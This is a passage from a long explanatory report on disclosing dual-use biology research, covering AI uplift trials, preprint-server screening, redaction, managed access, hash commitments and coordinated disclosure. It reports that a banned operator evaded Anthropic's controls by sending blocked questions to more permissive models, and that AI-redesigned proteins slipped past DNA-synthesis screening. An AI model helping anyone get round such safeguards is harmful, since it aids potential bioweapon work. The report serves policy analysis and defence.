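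*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, also casts doubt on the idea that poor hands-on skill explains the failures. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA, and found that only 29 people had tried an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original count had suggested that 56 people chose the right materials, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones.

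Bad advice from the AI models was therefore a large part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect future trials to find a larger effect, but this is a forecast, because they did not test beginners in a laboratory with the newer models. The 41% may also overstate how much good planning helped, since people who planned well may have worked more carefully too. Still, correct and specific information evidently mattered at this step, and a paper can supply it as well as a chatbot. The reanalysis is also an example of outsiders correcting a public result, though they needed the notebooks and transcripts as well as the paper.

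Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists, who already had the skills, used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The research involved chikungunya virus, bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, animal venoms, and toxins. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but safety filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the smallpox-family case, a stronger model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

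These cases show that some skilled scientists want AI help with risky work enough to evade controls. One operator returned within days of a ban and began sending blocked questions to more permissive models. The cases do not show how much AI sped up anyone's experiments, because Anthropic had no comparison group and chose its most notable cases. None of the five cases involved the company's most capable models. Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence that a biological threat is imminent.

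The tacit knowledge argument is therefore strongest when applied to beginners. It is much weaker for readers in the Goldilocks zone, such as a trained virologist or plant scientist who is missing only one result.

### The rare paper with an extreme downside

Critics of open posting can accept nearly all of this and still object to the default. They argue that even if openness does good on average across thousands of papers, that doesn't justify posting the one that could cause a disaster, especially since nobody can take it back once it is posted.

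Suppose 1,000 teams each have a paper ready, and one of the papers would do 1,000 points of harm. As in the earlier worked example, posting a paper at once is worth 2 points more than posting it after a review. If every team posts at once, they gain 2,000 points from speed and lose 1,000 to the dangerous paper. That leaves them 1,000 points ahead of a policy of reviewing every paper perfectly, or 1 point per paper on average.

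If a quick check picks out 20 papers for review, including the dangerous one, the other 980 go up immediately and the total is 1,960 points. The check would be worth having even if it caught the dangerous paper only one time in 20. A good average therefore doesn't justify posting everything if somebody can, with little effort, pick out the papers most likely to be dangerous.

The average may also be wrong. If the dangerous paper did a million points of harm, posting everything would be a terrible policy, but nobody could learn this from past papers unless the disaster had already happened.

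Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, so defenders of openness can reasonably insist on a plausible route from the paper to the harm. If nervous reviewers flagged 500 papers instead of 20, the delays would cancel out the benefit of catching the dangerous one. Zhang, who favours more oversight, also prefers proportionate measures to blanket restrictions, with delays or cuts only where the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit of immediate disclosure. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. For many papers, that would mean posting them in full.

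Hong and colleagues did much the same with their own study. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing it and then authorised its release.

### What the two sides would need to measure

The disagreement is partly factual. Researchers could learn how much posting helps defenders by comparing how soon people act after a preprint with how soon they act after a private warning. The Australian steroid study is a useful model because it measured what doctors did before the preprint, after it, and after the journal article.

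Measuring how much a paper helps attackers would require trials in which people of different skill levels attempt a harmless stand-in task with or without it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial of this kind for computer security, with 157 participants from several skill tiers, half of whom had AI tools. Biology trials are slower and more expensive. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

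Both sides also need to know how well a quick check works. Researchers could give reviewers a mix of old papers, including some that specialists consider dangerous, and count the misses, false alarms and days of delay. If reviewers caught most of the dangerous papers and flagged few others, posting without any check would be hard to defend.

No experiment can show how often a posted paper will lead to a catastrophe, so the estimate will have to come from expert judgment. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were known, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share who did.

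## Whether preprint servers can act as a safety check

If posting a preprint counts as release, the screeners at the preprint server are the last people who can stop a dangerous paper. They also check for many other things, and they usually finish within a few days.

### What the three servers look for

At bioRxiv, the second screener is an "Affiliate", a volunteer who runs a research group. An Affiliate who worries about a paper flags it for the staff, who can consult the server's founders, other Affiliates or outside advisers. The staff may return the paper for changes or decline it because they think it would be better shared after peer review. bioRxiv reported in 2022 that about 5% of submissions fail to meet its criteria. That figure includes papers declined for other reasons, such as not being biology, so refusals over danger must be rarer.

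medRxiv (2022) describes a similar process, with clinicians and other health professionals as the volunteers. Its staff also check for ethical approval, trial registration and details that could identify a patient.

Both servers have their volunteers consider whether posting a paper could harm the public, but their examples are mostly about false or misleading claims. bioRxiv mentions papers that dispute the link between tobacco and cancer, and medRxiv mentions papers that might discourage people from following public health measures. The wheat team's paper is dangerous because its findings are correct, so an Affiliate with the tobacco example in mind might miss the danger. medRxiv does better here because its FAQ lists dual-use research of concern among the material it screens for.

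arXiv has no such rule. Its *Submission Guidelines* describe moderation as a check that material is "appropriate and topical", and mention offensive, unscientific and plagiarised work. arXiv's fuller list of reasons for declining a paper covers matters such as poor scholarship and lack of originality, but not danger. The list is not exhaustive, and arXiv reserves the right to decline anything, so a worried moderator could act. Nothing in the stated rules prompts a moderator to worry.

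| Server | Who screens | Stated rule on danger | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Staff, then a volunteer research leader | Potential for public harm | 24 to 48 hours |
| medRxiv | Staff, then a volunteer health professional | Potential for public harm, including dual-use research of concern | 2 to 4 days |
| arXiv | Staff and volunteer specialists | None | Often the same day |

A paper submitted to arXiv by 2 p.m. New York time generally appears online at 8 p.m. that day. If moderators put a paper on hold, they usually resolve the hold within 48 hours, according to arXiv's help page *Why is my submission on Hold?*. In November 2025, the two biomedical servers credited their Affiliates with getting preprints online about 48 hours after submission (bioRxiv & medRxiv, 2025). These times include waiting, and a busy volunteer may spend only a few minutes on any one paper.

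arXiv has recently become stricter, but about something else. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked text from an AI model now risk a year's suspension. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). A moderator can confirm that a reference is fake by looking it up. Judging whether a true result is dangerous takes much longer.

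These checks barely cover some risky material. medRxiv posts supplementary files "as is", though its screeners must be able to open them, and the wheat team's sequence data might be in such a file. Neither biomedical server accepts standalone laboratory protocols, so authors post them in other repositories. medRxiv accepts papers only in English because it cannot screen for dangerous content in other languages, but it suggests that authors link to versions in those languages hosted elsewhere.

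### What has changed since 2022

The stated rules have changed little since Smith and Sandbrink compared them for their 2022 article. They read the public policies of bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv and searched for terms such as "dual-use" and "dangerous". bioRxiv and medRxiv both mentioned biosecurity or dual-use research, but arXiv's explanation of moderation did not, although arXiv accepts quantitative biology. They also cite an earlier analysis in which only 68% of preprint servers screened or moderated articles before making them public.

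A written rule doesn't show how strictly a server applies it. Smith and Sandbrink found several papers on bioRxiv that described ways to engineer viruses, and inferred that its standard was fairly permissive. They also knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv rejected over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. Those concerns weren't necessarily about misuse, but a dangerous paper rejected by one server could likewise be posted on another.

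medRxiv started out stricter. When it launched in 2019, one of its founders said it would "almost certainly not post" studies of pathogens that could cause harm, and it turned away work on pathogens with pandemic potential. Then COVID-19 arrived, and medRxiv began accepting research on the new coronavirus. Its founders argued that knowledge about variants needed to spread quickly.

That decision was reasonable because the virus was already everywhere and vaccine makers needed the information more than any attacker did. But it made the screener's job harder. A volunteer can apply a ban on a class of pathogens in a minute by reading the title. Once the server accepts such work, someone has to distinguish a useful study of a variant from one that mainly shows how to make a worse virus. Musunuri and colleagues warn that an emergency can also make reviewers more tolerant of risk, so they may be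 least inclined to refuse papers when the judgments are harder.

### A search through bioRxiv

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much worrying material gets through. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025, all of which had passed the server's screening.

Sharma and colleagues first searched for keywords covering dangerous pathogens and toxins, along with related technical and policy terms, and kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5% of those searched. They then had the language model GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, such as making a pathogen deadlier or able to infect new species. Three covered pandemic potential, and five covered technical detail that might help someone misuse the work. The model scored every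 paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the pipeline flagged papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

It flagged 232 of the 1,000.

| Why the pipeline flagged a paper | Papers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use research of concern | 114 |
| Pandemic potential | 142 |
| Worrying technical detail | 53 |
| Both of the first two | 56 |
| All three | 13 |
| At least one | 232 |

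If the 1,000 papers were typical of the 2,361, the pipeline would have flagged about 548 of the 2,361, or roughly 1% of the whole collection. The 1,000 may not be typical, because Sharma and colleagues chose the newest papers instead of a random sample.

Even the 1% figure estimates how many preprints would be flagged, not how many are dangerous. A score of 3 requires only clear indirect evidence or some partial direct evidence, and the model could count an experiment's design as indirect evidence. One criterion is whether the work involves a pathogen that could spread widely, as much ordinary flu research does. About half of the flagged papers met none of the nine criteria for dual-use research of concern. Counting only papers that met at least one would lower the estimate to about 0.5%.

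Sharma and colleagues describe one flagged paper, on how a bat coronavirus infects human cells. They call its aim legitimate and do not accuse its authors of negligence. *PLOS Pathogens* published the study in 2026. A specialist might well agree with that decision, in which case the flag was a false alarm.

The scores also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, and none reached 0.80. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33, on whether a paper revealed how to make or obtain a dangerous agent, which is one of the most important things for a safety check to get right.

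The choice of model mattered even more. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 1.16 across all the criteria, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. A server using gpt-oss-120b would presumably flag far fewer papers, and nobody has shown which model's scores are more accurate.

As a control, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had left out, which averaged 0.02, and 500 random arXiv papers, which averaged 0.001. The models evidently give low scores to papers unrelated to dangerous pathogens. The control doesn't test the harder task of telling a dangerous paper about a virus from a harmless one about the same virus. Testing that would require a panel of experts to label a large sample by hand, and Sharma and colleagues list the lack of such a panel as a limitation.

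The pipeline could also miss dangerous papers. It did not screen methods sections, data or code, where the most usable details tend to be. Its list of agents covers mostly human and animal diseases, with a few crop diseases. The wheat team's paper concerns a common fungus, so the keyword stage would probably have filtered it out before it reached the language model.

The study therefore shows that openly posted abstracts often touch on sensitive subjects. It can't show whether bioRxiv's Affiliates are missing papers they should stop, because an Affiliate may have considered each of the 232 papers and rightly let it through.

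### How journals have done

Preprint servers look weak compared with an ideal reviewer, but less so compared with most journals. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which David Resnik and colleagues wrote to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% (about 12) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term, and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

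That survey is more than a decade old, and journals that replied may have been more interested in the subject than those that didn't. Still, two large servers now ask a scientist whether each paper could harm the public, and most journals in the survey had no policy for doing this.

The American Society for Microbiology is the main exception. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Casadevall, Dermody and colleagues, 2015) points out that microbiologists have had more reason than most to think about misuse, since some microbes could serve as weapons. According to Stanford's *Biorisk Management Case Study*, the society's 16 journals automatically search manuscripts for worrying keywords, including the names of agents on the US government's control list. People then work through a set of questions about each manuscript, and in-house experts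 make the final decision. According to Science Editor, referees can also alert the editor by ticking a box on the review form.

This is close to what Sharma and colleagues propose for preprints. The important difference is that in the society's process, specialists judge the papers that keywords flag. The society also has weeks to do this, because nobody expects a journal to decide in two days.

Journals that do find a risky paper rarely reject it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors have almost always published papers on enhanced viruses in full, usually after asking for more detail about laboratory safety, and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value. It attributes this partly to a 1985 presidential directive, under which the US government either classifies fundamental research or leaves it free to publish. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries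 of open science and innovation* likewise finds that journals and referees hardly ever reject a submission on safety or security grounds.

Journal review may not be much of a safety check for preprints to skip. An author who posts first usually avoids only a few questions and an editorial, and occasionally a cut or a refusal. This weakens the complaint that preprints bypass journals, but it also suggests that journals may not have an effective method for servers to copy.

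### When one willing server is enough

One server's refusal doesn't stop another from posting the paper. Suppose the wheat team submits its preprint to five servers in turn, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing it. The paper stays offline only if all five refuse, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one server posts it is about 67%.

| Number of servers | Chance of posting if each refuses 80% of the time | Chance of posting if each refuses 95% of the time |
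|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when each of several well-meaning parties can act alone in a way that affects everyone. The party that acts tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger. An honest mistake is enough, and the more parties there are, the more likely one of them is to make one.

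The 67% figure depends on the servers judging independently and the authors continuing to try. Real servers probably make similar mistakes, because they look for similar things. bioRxiv and medRxiv also belong to the same non-profit organisation, openRxiv. If all five servers always reached the same verdict, the chance of posting would fall to 20%. Some authors would also take the first refusal seriously and stop.

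On the other hand, a server that doesn't screen for misuse effectively has a refusal rate of zero. If the team's paper fits such a server's scope, the chance of posting it is close to 100%, however strictly other servers screen. arXiv might reject the wheat paper because it is mostly laboratory genetics, but a computational paper that predicted the same genetic change would fit arXiv's quantitative biology section.

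Journals have the same problem. Two journals rejected the horsepox synthesis paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so these rejections weren't simply judgments about safety. *PLOS ONE*'s own dual-use committee considered the risks, and it may have been right to approve the paper, given how much specialists disagree about it. But that approval was enough for publication, and even if the earlier editors had been certain that the paper was too dangerous to print, they could only have argued against it.

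The curse is worse for preprints because authors can try again quickly. A journal may hold a paper for months before refusing it, and most journals forbid authors to submit a paper to two journals at once. An author whom bioRxiv turns down on Wednesday could post the paper on another server by Friday.

### Sharing refusals

Smith and Sandbrink suggest that if one server flags an article as worrying, the others should agree not to post it until it has been peer reviewed. They think this is feasible because there are few prominent servers compared with the number of journals. They name five: bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv, OSF Preprints and Preprints.org.

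In the example above, a shared flag would cut the chance of posting from 67% to 20%, even if no server got better at spotting danger, because the first refusal would apply to every server.

A flag shared between servers would block more harmless papers. Suppose each server independently makes the mistake of refusing 2% of the harmless pathogen papers it receives. At present, authors can try a second server, and only about one paper in 2,500 would be wrongly refused by both. With a shared flag, the first refusal would be enough to block a paper, so one in 50 would be blocked. Trying another server lets dangerous papers get out, but it also gives authors a second opinion. A shared flag would therefore need a quick appeal to someone other than the original screener.

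Under Smith and Sandbrink's proposal, the wait ends with peer review, which is poorly suited to a paper that is dangerous because its findings are correct. A referee would confirm that the wheat result is sound, and the flag would lapse. The delay might still help if it gave plant health agencies time to prepare, or if the journal had a dual-use process like the one the microbiologists have.

Servers would also have to share information about manuscripts that are not public. Their plagiarism software can recognise a paper that is already online, and medRxiv refuses papers that other servers have posted, but these checks cannot detect that another server has refused a paper. The servers could exchange titles and authors' names, or a digital fingerprint of the text, but they would need authors' permission. The simpler methods might also miss a paper with a new title and a rewritten abstract.

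*Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal on an online forum, quotes Richard Sever, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, as saying that those two servers and arXiv "already communicate regularly". Sever also said that screening for dual-use papers was desirable and happened to some extent. The proposal came from someone who admitted to having about three hours' experience in biosecurity, but some of the people who replied had much more. One of these more experienced people pointed out that there was no agreed set of best practices for publishers to adopt. The US policy of July 2026 doesn't provide one or mention preprints.

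### Asking the authors

The easiest reform is to have authors declare dual-use risks. *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* have asked authors to identify their own work as possible dual-use research of concern, according to Science Editor. Smith and Sandbrink want preprint servers to require a statement that a paper has no dual-use potential, and to reject papers without one. Taken literally, this would exclude a lot of useful virology. A form that asked authors to describe any risk and what they had done about it would be easier to answer honestly.

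Authors know their work better than any screener, and a question on a form may prompt them to think about misuse for the first time. But the question would do little about authors who want to post quickly and can see that answering "no" is faster. Its wording also matters. Sharma and colleagues note that a reporting checklist that journals tried out between 2017 and 2019 gave authors an empty box for dual-use oversight, with no structure for showing how they had assessed the risk.

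Sharma and colleagues suggest checkboxes instead, partly so that others can filter papers by the answers. Only screeners should see the answers, because a public tag marking dual-use papers would let anyone search the whole server for them, creating an attention hazard.

Publishing the rules carries a milder form of the same risk. One reply to the forum proposal warned that detailed grounds for rejection could show less sophisticated attackers which topics experts consider most dangerous. Servers could avoid this by publishing the general standard and how to appeal, while keeping the detailed criteria private.

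### Letting software choose what people read

Automated triage would use software to pick out papers for an expert to read before they are posted. The workload looks manageable. If Sharma and colleagues' pipeline flagged 548 papers over two years, an expert would see about five a week. At two hours each, which is only a guess, reading them would take a little over one working day a week. At the same rate, reading everything the keyword search caught would take about 45 hours a week, and reading the whole collection would take about 25 full-time readers.

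Most of the flags would be false alarms. Suppose that five of the 52,713 papers were dangerous and that the software caught four of them. The expert would read 548 papers to find those four, so a flagged paper would have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. In the earlier example, a full review was worth the delay only if that chance was above about 2.8%, unless the potential harm was much greater than the example assumed. A flag alone would therefore seldom justify holding a paper for weeks, though it could easily justify another day or two for someone with the right training to read the methods and supplementary files.

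An expert who finds nothing dangerous in the first 100 flagged papers may stop reading carefully for the next 100. A server could guard against this by occasionally adding an old paper that specialists consider dangerous to the flagged ones, which would also measure how often experts miss such papers.

bioRxiv could start without changing any rule, since its staff can already consult outside advisers. It would need a few people with biosecurity training who could answer within a day. Smith and Sandbrink suspect that a shortage of such people is the main bottleneck, and propose that funders pay for them.

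### Authors who go elsewhere

Even if all servers agreed on screening, an author could still put a PDF on a personal website. The forum proposal acknowledges that strict screening could backfire, because an author angry at a refusal might post the paper on social media, where it could reach far more people than it would have on bioRxiv. The reply that warned against detailed grounds for rejection also raised the possibility that refused papers would collect on whichever site still accepted them, making dangerous material easier to find.

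Most scientists still have good reasons to use a recognised server. It gives them a dated, citable record and puts the paper in front of the right readers, and a personal website does neither as well. Careless authors are probably more common than malicious ones, and some would reconsider after learning from a refusal that an informed stranger thinks their paper could hurt people.

Preprint servers are a weak check because authors can choose between recognised servers. Smith and Sandbrink observe that authors gain little from picking one server over another, so they have little reason to avoid the one with the least screening. Funders and universities could change this by accepting preprints only from servers that screen for misuse. HHMI, which already requires its scientists to post preprints, could add that condition to its policy. arXiv would then have to start screening for misuse or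 lose those papers.

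## Sharing part of a result without posting all of it

Preprint servers mostly decide whether to post a whole manuscript, but authors have more choices. They usually post to get priority, feedback and credit, and they can get some of each without making every detail public. The wheat team could leave the genetic change out of its preprint, show it only to approved people, or publish evidence that it has a finding while keeping the finding secret.

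### Redaction and the botulinum toxin

*Redaction* here means deliberately leaving out information that a paper would normally contain. The best-known example in biology began when Stephen Arnon's team at California's state health department found that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin. It would be the first new type in more than 40 years, and the team reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it.

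In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers that reported a new botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence. The journal waived its rule that authors deposit such data publicly. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) praised the decision and said they knew of no earlier case of a life-science journal redacting data for security reasons. They also listed questions the decision left open, including who counted as a responsible scientist, who could see the sequence, and when the secrecy would end.

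According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), Arnon turned down other botulinum specialists who asked for the sequence or the bacteria. One of them, Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote to the journal that outside researchers could not judge whether the toxin was new. Another, Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for the bacteria in 2011 and received them in January 2014.

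The health department told reporters that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld, then admitted that this was untrue. Korch (2014) confirmed on behalf of the US health department, in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, that the government had not recommended withholding the sequence.

The alarm faded once other scientists had the bacteria. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, reported in June 2015 that researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin had blocked the toxin completely with a licensed antitoxin. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Arnon's team had used an older antitoxin, which may have been weaker. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, had already published the sequence in December 2014.

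The papers omitted the sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work, and the refusal to share the bacteria delayed the experiments that found one that did. The journal's editors had expected Arnon to share both with reputable scientists but had not set up a way to ensure this. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, argued in a commentary that the team could have sent out the sequence under confidentiality agreements. He also suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that a "sunset clause" could require their eventual release. One of the journal's referees had similarly proposed publishing everything after a year or two, once countermeasures existed.

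A redacted paper provides no evidence about the part left out. Redaction hides the details but not the idea, and it fails if someone else works out the details or obtains them. Arnon worried that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law, and told the editors that the team had deleted emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives. A wheat team at a public university might also be exposed to records requests.

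### Managed access and the AI-designed proteins

Under *managed access*, authors publish most of a study and share the sensitive part with approved applicants under stated conditions. The botulinum papers had no such channel. AI developers do something similar when they release a model in stages.

The most prominent recent example is a Microsoft-led study of the software that companies making DNA to order use to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that software would recognise harmful proteins after an AI tool had redesigned them. According to heise online's *Study*, the team generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins as computer files and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands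 got through. *The Paraphrase Project* (Horvitz) describes how the team then worked with four DNA synthesis companies on software updates that catch far more of these variants.

The team had posted a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024, ten months before *Science* published the study. The preprint described how AI tools could disguise harmful proteins from screening software, how the companies and researchers had organised their response, and what they recommended. This gave the authors a dated public record and let other scientists discuss the weakness while the redesigned sequences stayed private.

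The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by hazard. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and why they want the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides who gets access, and successful applicants sign a usage agreement. Under the arrangement, material can be made public once the risk has passed, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

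Under managed access, a few independent people can check the withheld part of a result, and everyone else can rely on their verdict. A committee, rather than the authors, decides who gets access, which would have helped in the botulinum case. The method fails if an approved reader leaks the file, if the committee turns away honest applicants it doesn't know, or if the money runs out. Somebody also has to run the system for as long as the data are dangerous, and few laboratories could arrange that for a single preprint.

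### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes a standing system for governing new data about pathogens. Such a system would spare each team from building its own. More than 100 researchers have endorsed governing a narrow band of biological data as strictly as health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

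The proposal is mainly about what AI models can learn from data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved at some of them after other researchers trained it further on the missing kind of data. This suggests that data controls can limit a model, but that anyone with public data can undo the limit. The proposal therefore covers only newly created data.

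It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Users whose access the data provider manages and logs |
| 2 | How animal viruses with pandemic potential spread between species, survive or avoid detection | Users with an accredited identity |
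| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure facility |
| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who pass a further screening, in a secure facility |

The secure facilities are called *trusted research environments*. Researchers send in their code instead of downloading the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use such a system to study patient records.

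Lead researchers would classify their data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and researchers could appeal. Unlike the US policy of July 2026, the rules would apply equally to scientists with private funding and those with government grants.

Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses to test. They assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone, but acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Data released during an outbreak would stay public after it ended, so each serious outbreak would permanently reduce the data the system protects.

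The levels would not help the wheat team. Every restricted category concerns viruses, so data on a resistant fungus would be classed as level 0.

### Hash commitments

If the wheat team says nothing until a new fungicide is ready, a rival might find the same genetic change and take the credit. A *hash commitment* would let the team prove later what it knows now. It uses a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the string to the file, or to find two files that share a string.

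1. The team puts its manuscript and data in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-3.
3. It publishes the resulting string somewhere that records the date.
4. It keeps the file safe and unaltered.
5. When the danger has passed, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the same function and check that the strings match.

The random number stops people from guessing what was hashed. If the team hashed only a predictable sentence naming the genetic change, a rival could hash every possible version and look for a match. A gene 1,500 letters long has 4,500 possible single-letter changes, since each letter could become any of three others, and a laptop could try them all in under a second.

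A matching string proves that the team had this exact file by the date the string became public, but not that the file is correct. A dishonest team could publish 4,500 strings, one for each possible change, and later reveal only the file behind the right one. Readers should ask how many strings a team has published and what happened to the others.

Anthropic has used this method on a large scale for software. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, over 99% of them still unpatched. They admitted that withholding the details made some claims "difficult to verify", and published hashes of several findings to hold themselves to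 account.

Anthropic (2026) has since built a public ledger with one hash per finding. Until Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. Severity ratings appear after the report, and the software's name after the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so outsiders can at least count them.

The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and notes that it can be earlier than the date anyone computed the hash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, adds that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, and that its reveal dates did not match the days the findings appeared. In a dispute over priority, only the day outsiders could first see the hash would count. The wheat team would do better to put its hash in a preprint or another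 archive that it does not control.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. A hash lets a critic like Schneier check the claim eventually, but not while people are deciding how worried to be.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets other people check some claims immediately without seeing the information that makes them true. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5, with a proof that it ran correctly. Anyone can verify the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

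Google used this method on 31 March 2026. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware in earlier estimates. The attack would take a few minutes and require fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google withheld the *circuits*, the sequences of operations for the attack. Symbolic Software (2026) considered this a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

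In Google's proof, the secret input is a circuit, and the public program is a simulator. The simulator runs the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks every answer, and counts the operations and qubits. This gives strong evidence that Google has a circuit that works within the stated limits. The proof covers one step, which the full attack repeats many times. The estimate that the attack would take a few minutes also depends on assumptions about hardware that does not yet exist, and experts have to judge those assumptions in the ordinary way.

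Two weeks later, Trail of Bits, a security company, forged a better proof without any advance in quantum computing. It had found two bugs in Google's simulator. One allowed steps that are impossible on a real quantum computer, and the other let a circuit perform its most resource-intensive operations without the simulator counting them. The forged circuit appeared to use none of those operations, compared with at least 2.1 million in Google's versions, and it passed Google's original checker. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand.

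Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof makes readers trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the simulator. The hidden part of a result can be safe to rely on if the program that checks it is completely open and people have spent a while trying to break it.

The wheat team couldn't use this method for its main claim, because no computer program can establish that a living fungus survives a fungicide. Computational biologists might be able to use it for some of their results. For example, the Microsoft-led team could in principle have proved that it had sequences that a given version of the screening software missed, without revealing any of them.

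### Coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the people who can fix a weakness first and the public later. Babbush and Neven describe it as computer security's compromise between saying nothing, which leaves users ignorant, and publishing everything at once, which helps attackers. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, now covers it. The finder usually sets a deadline so that a company cannot stay silent indefinitely. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each finding they had committed to within 90 days of reporting it, with 45 more days if necessary.

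The method assumes that someone is responsible for the weakness and can repair it in about that time. Repairs can lag badly even in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger on 2 November.

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
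| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

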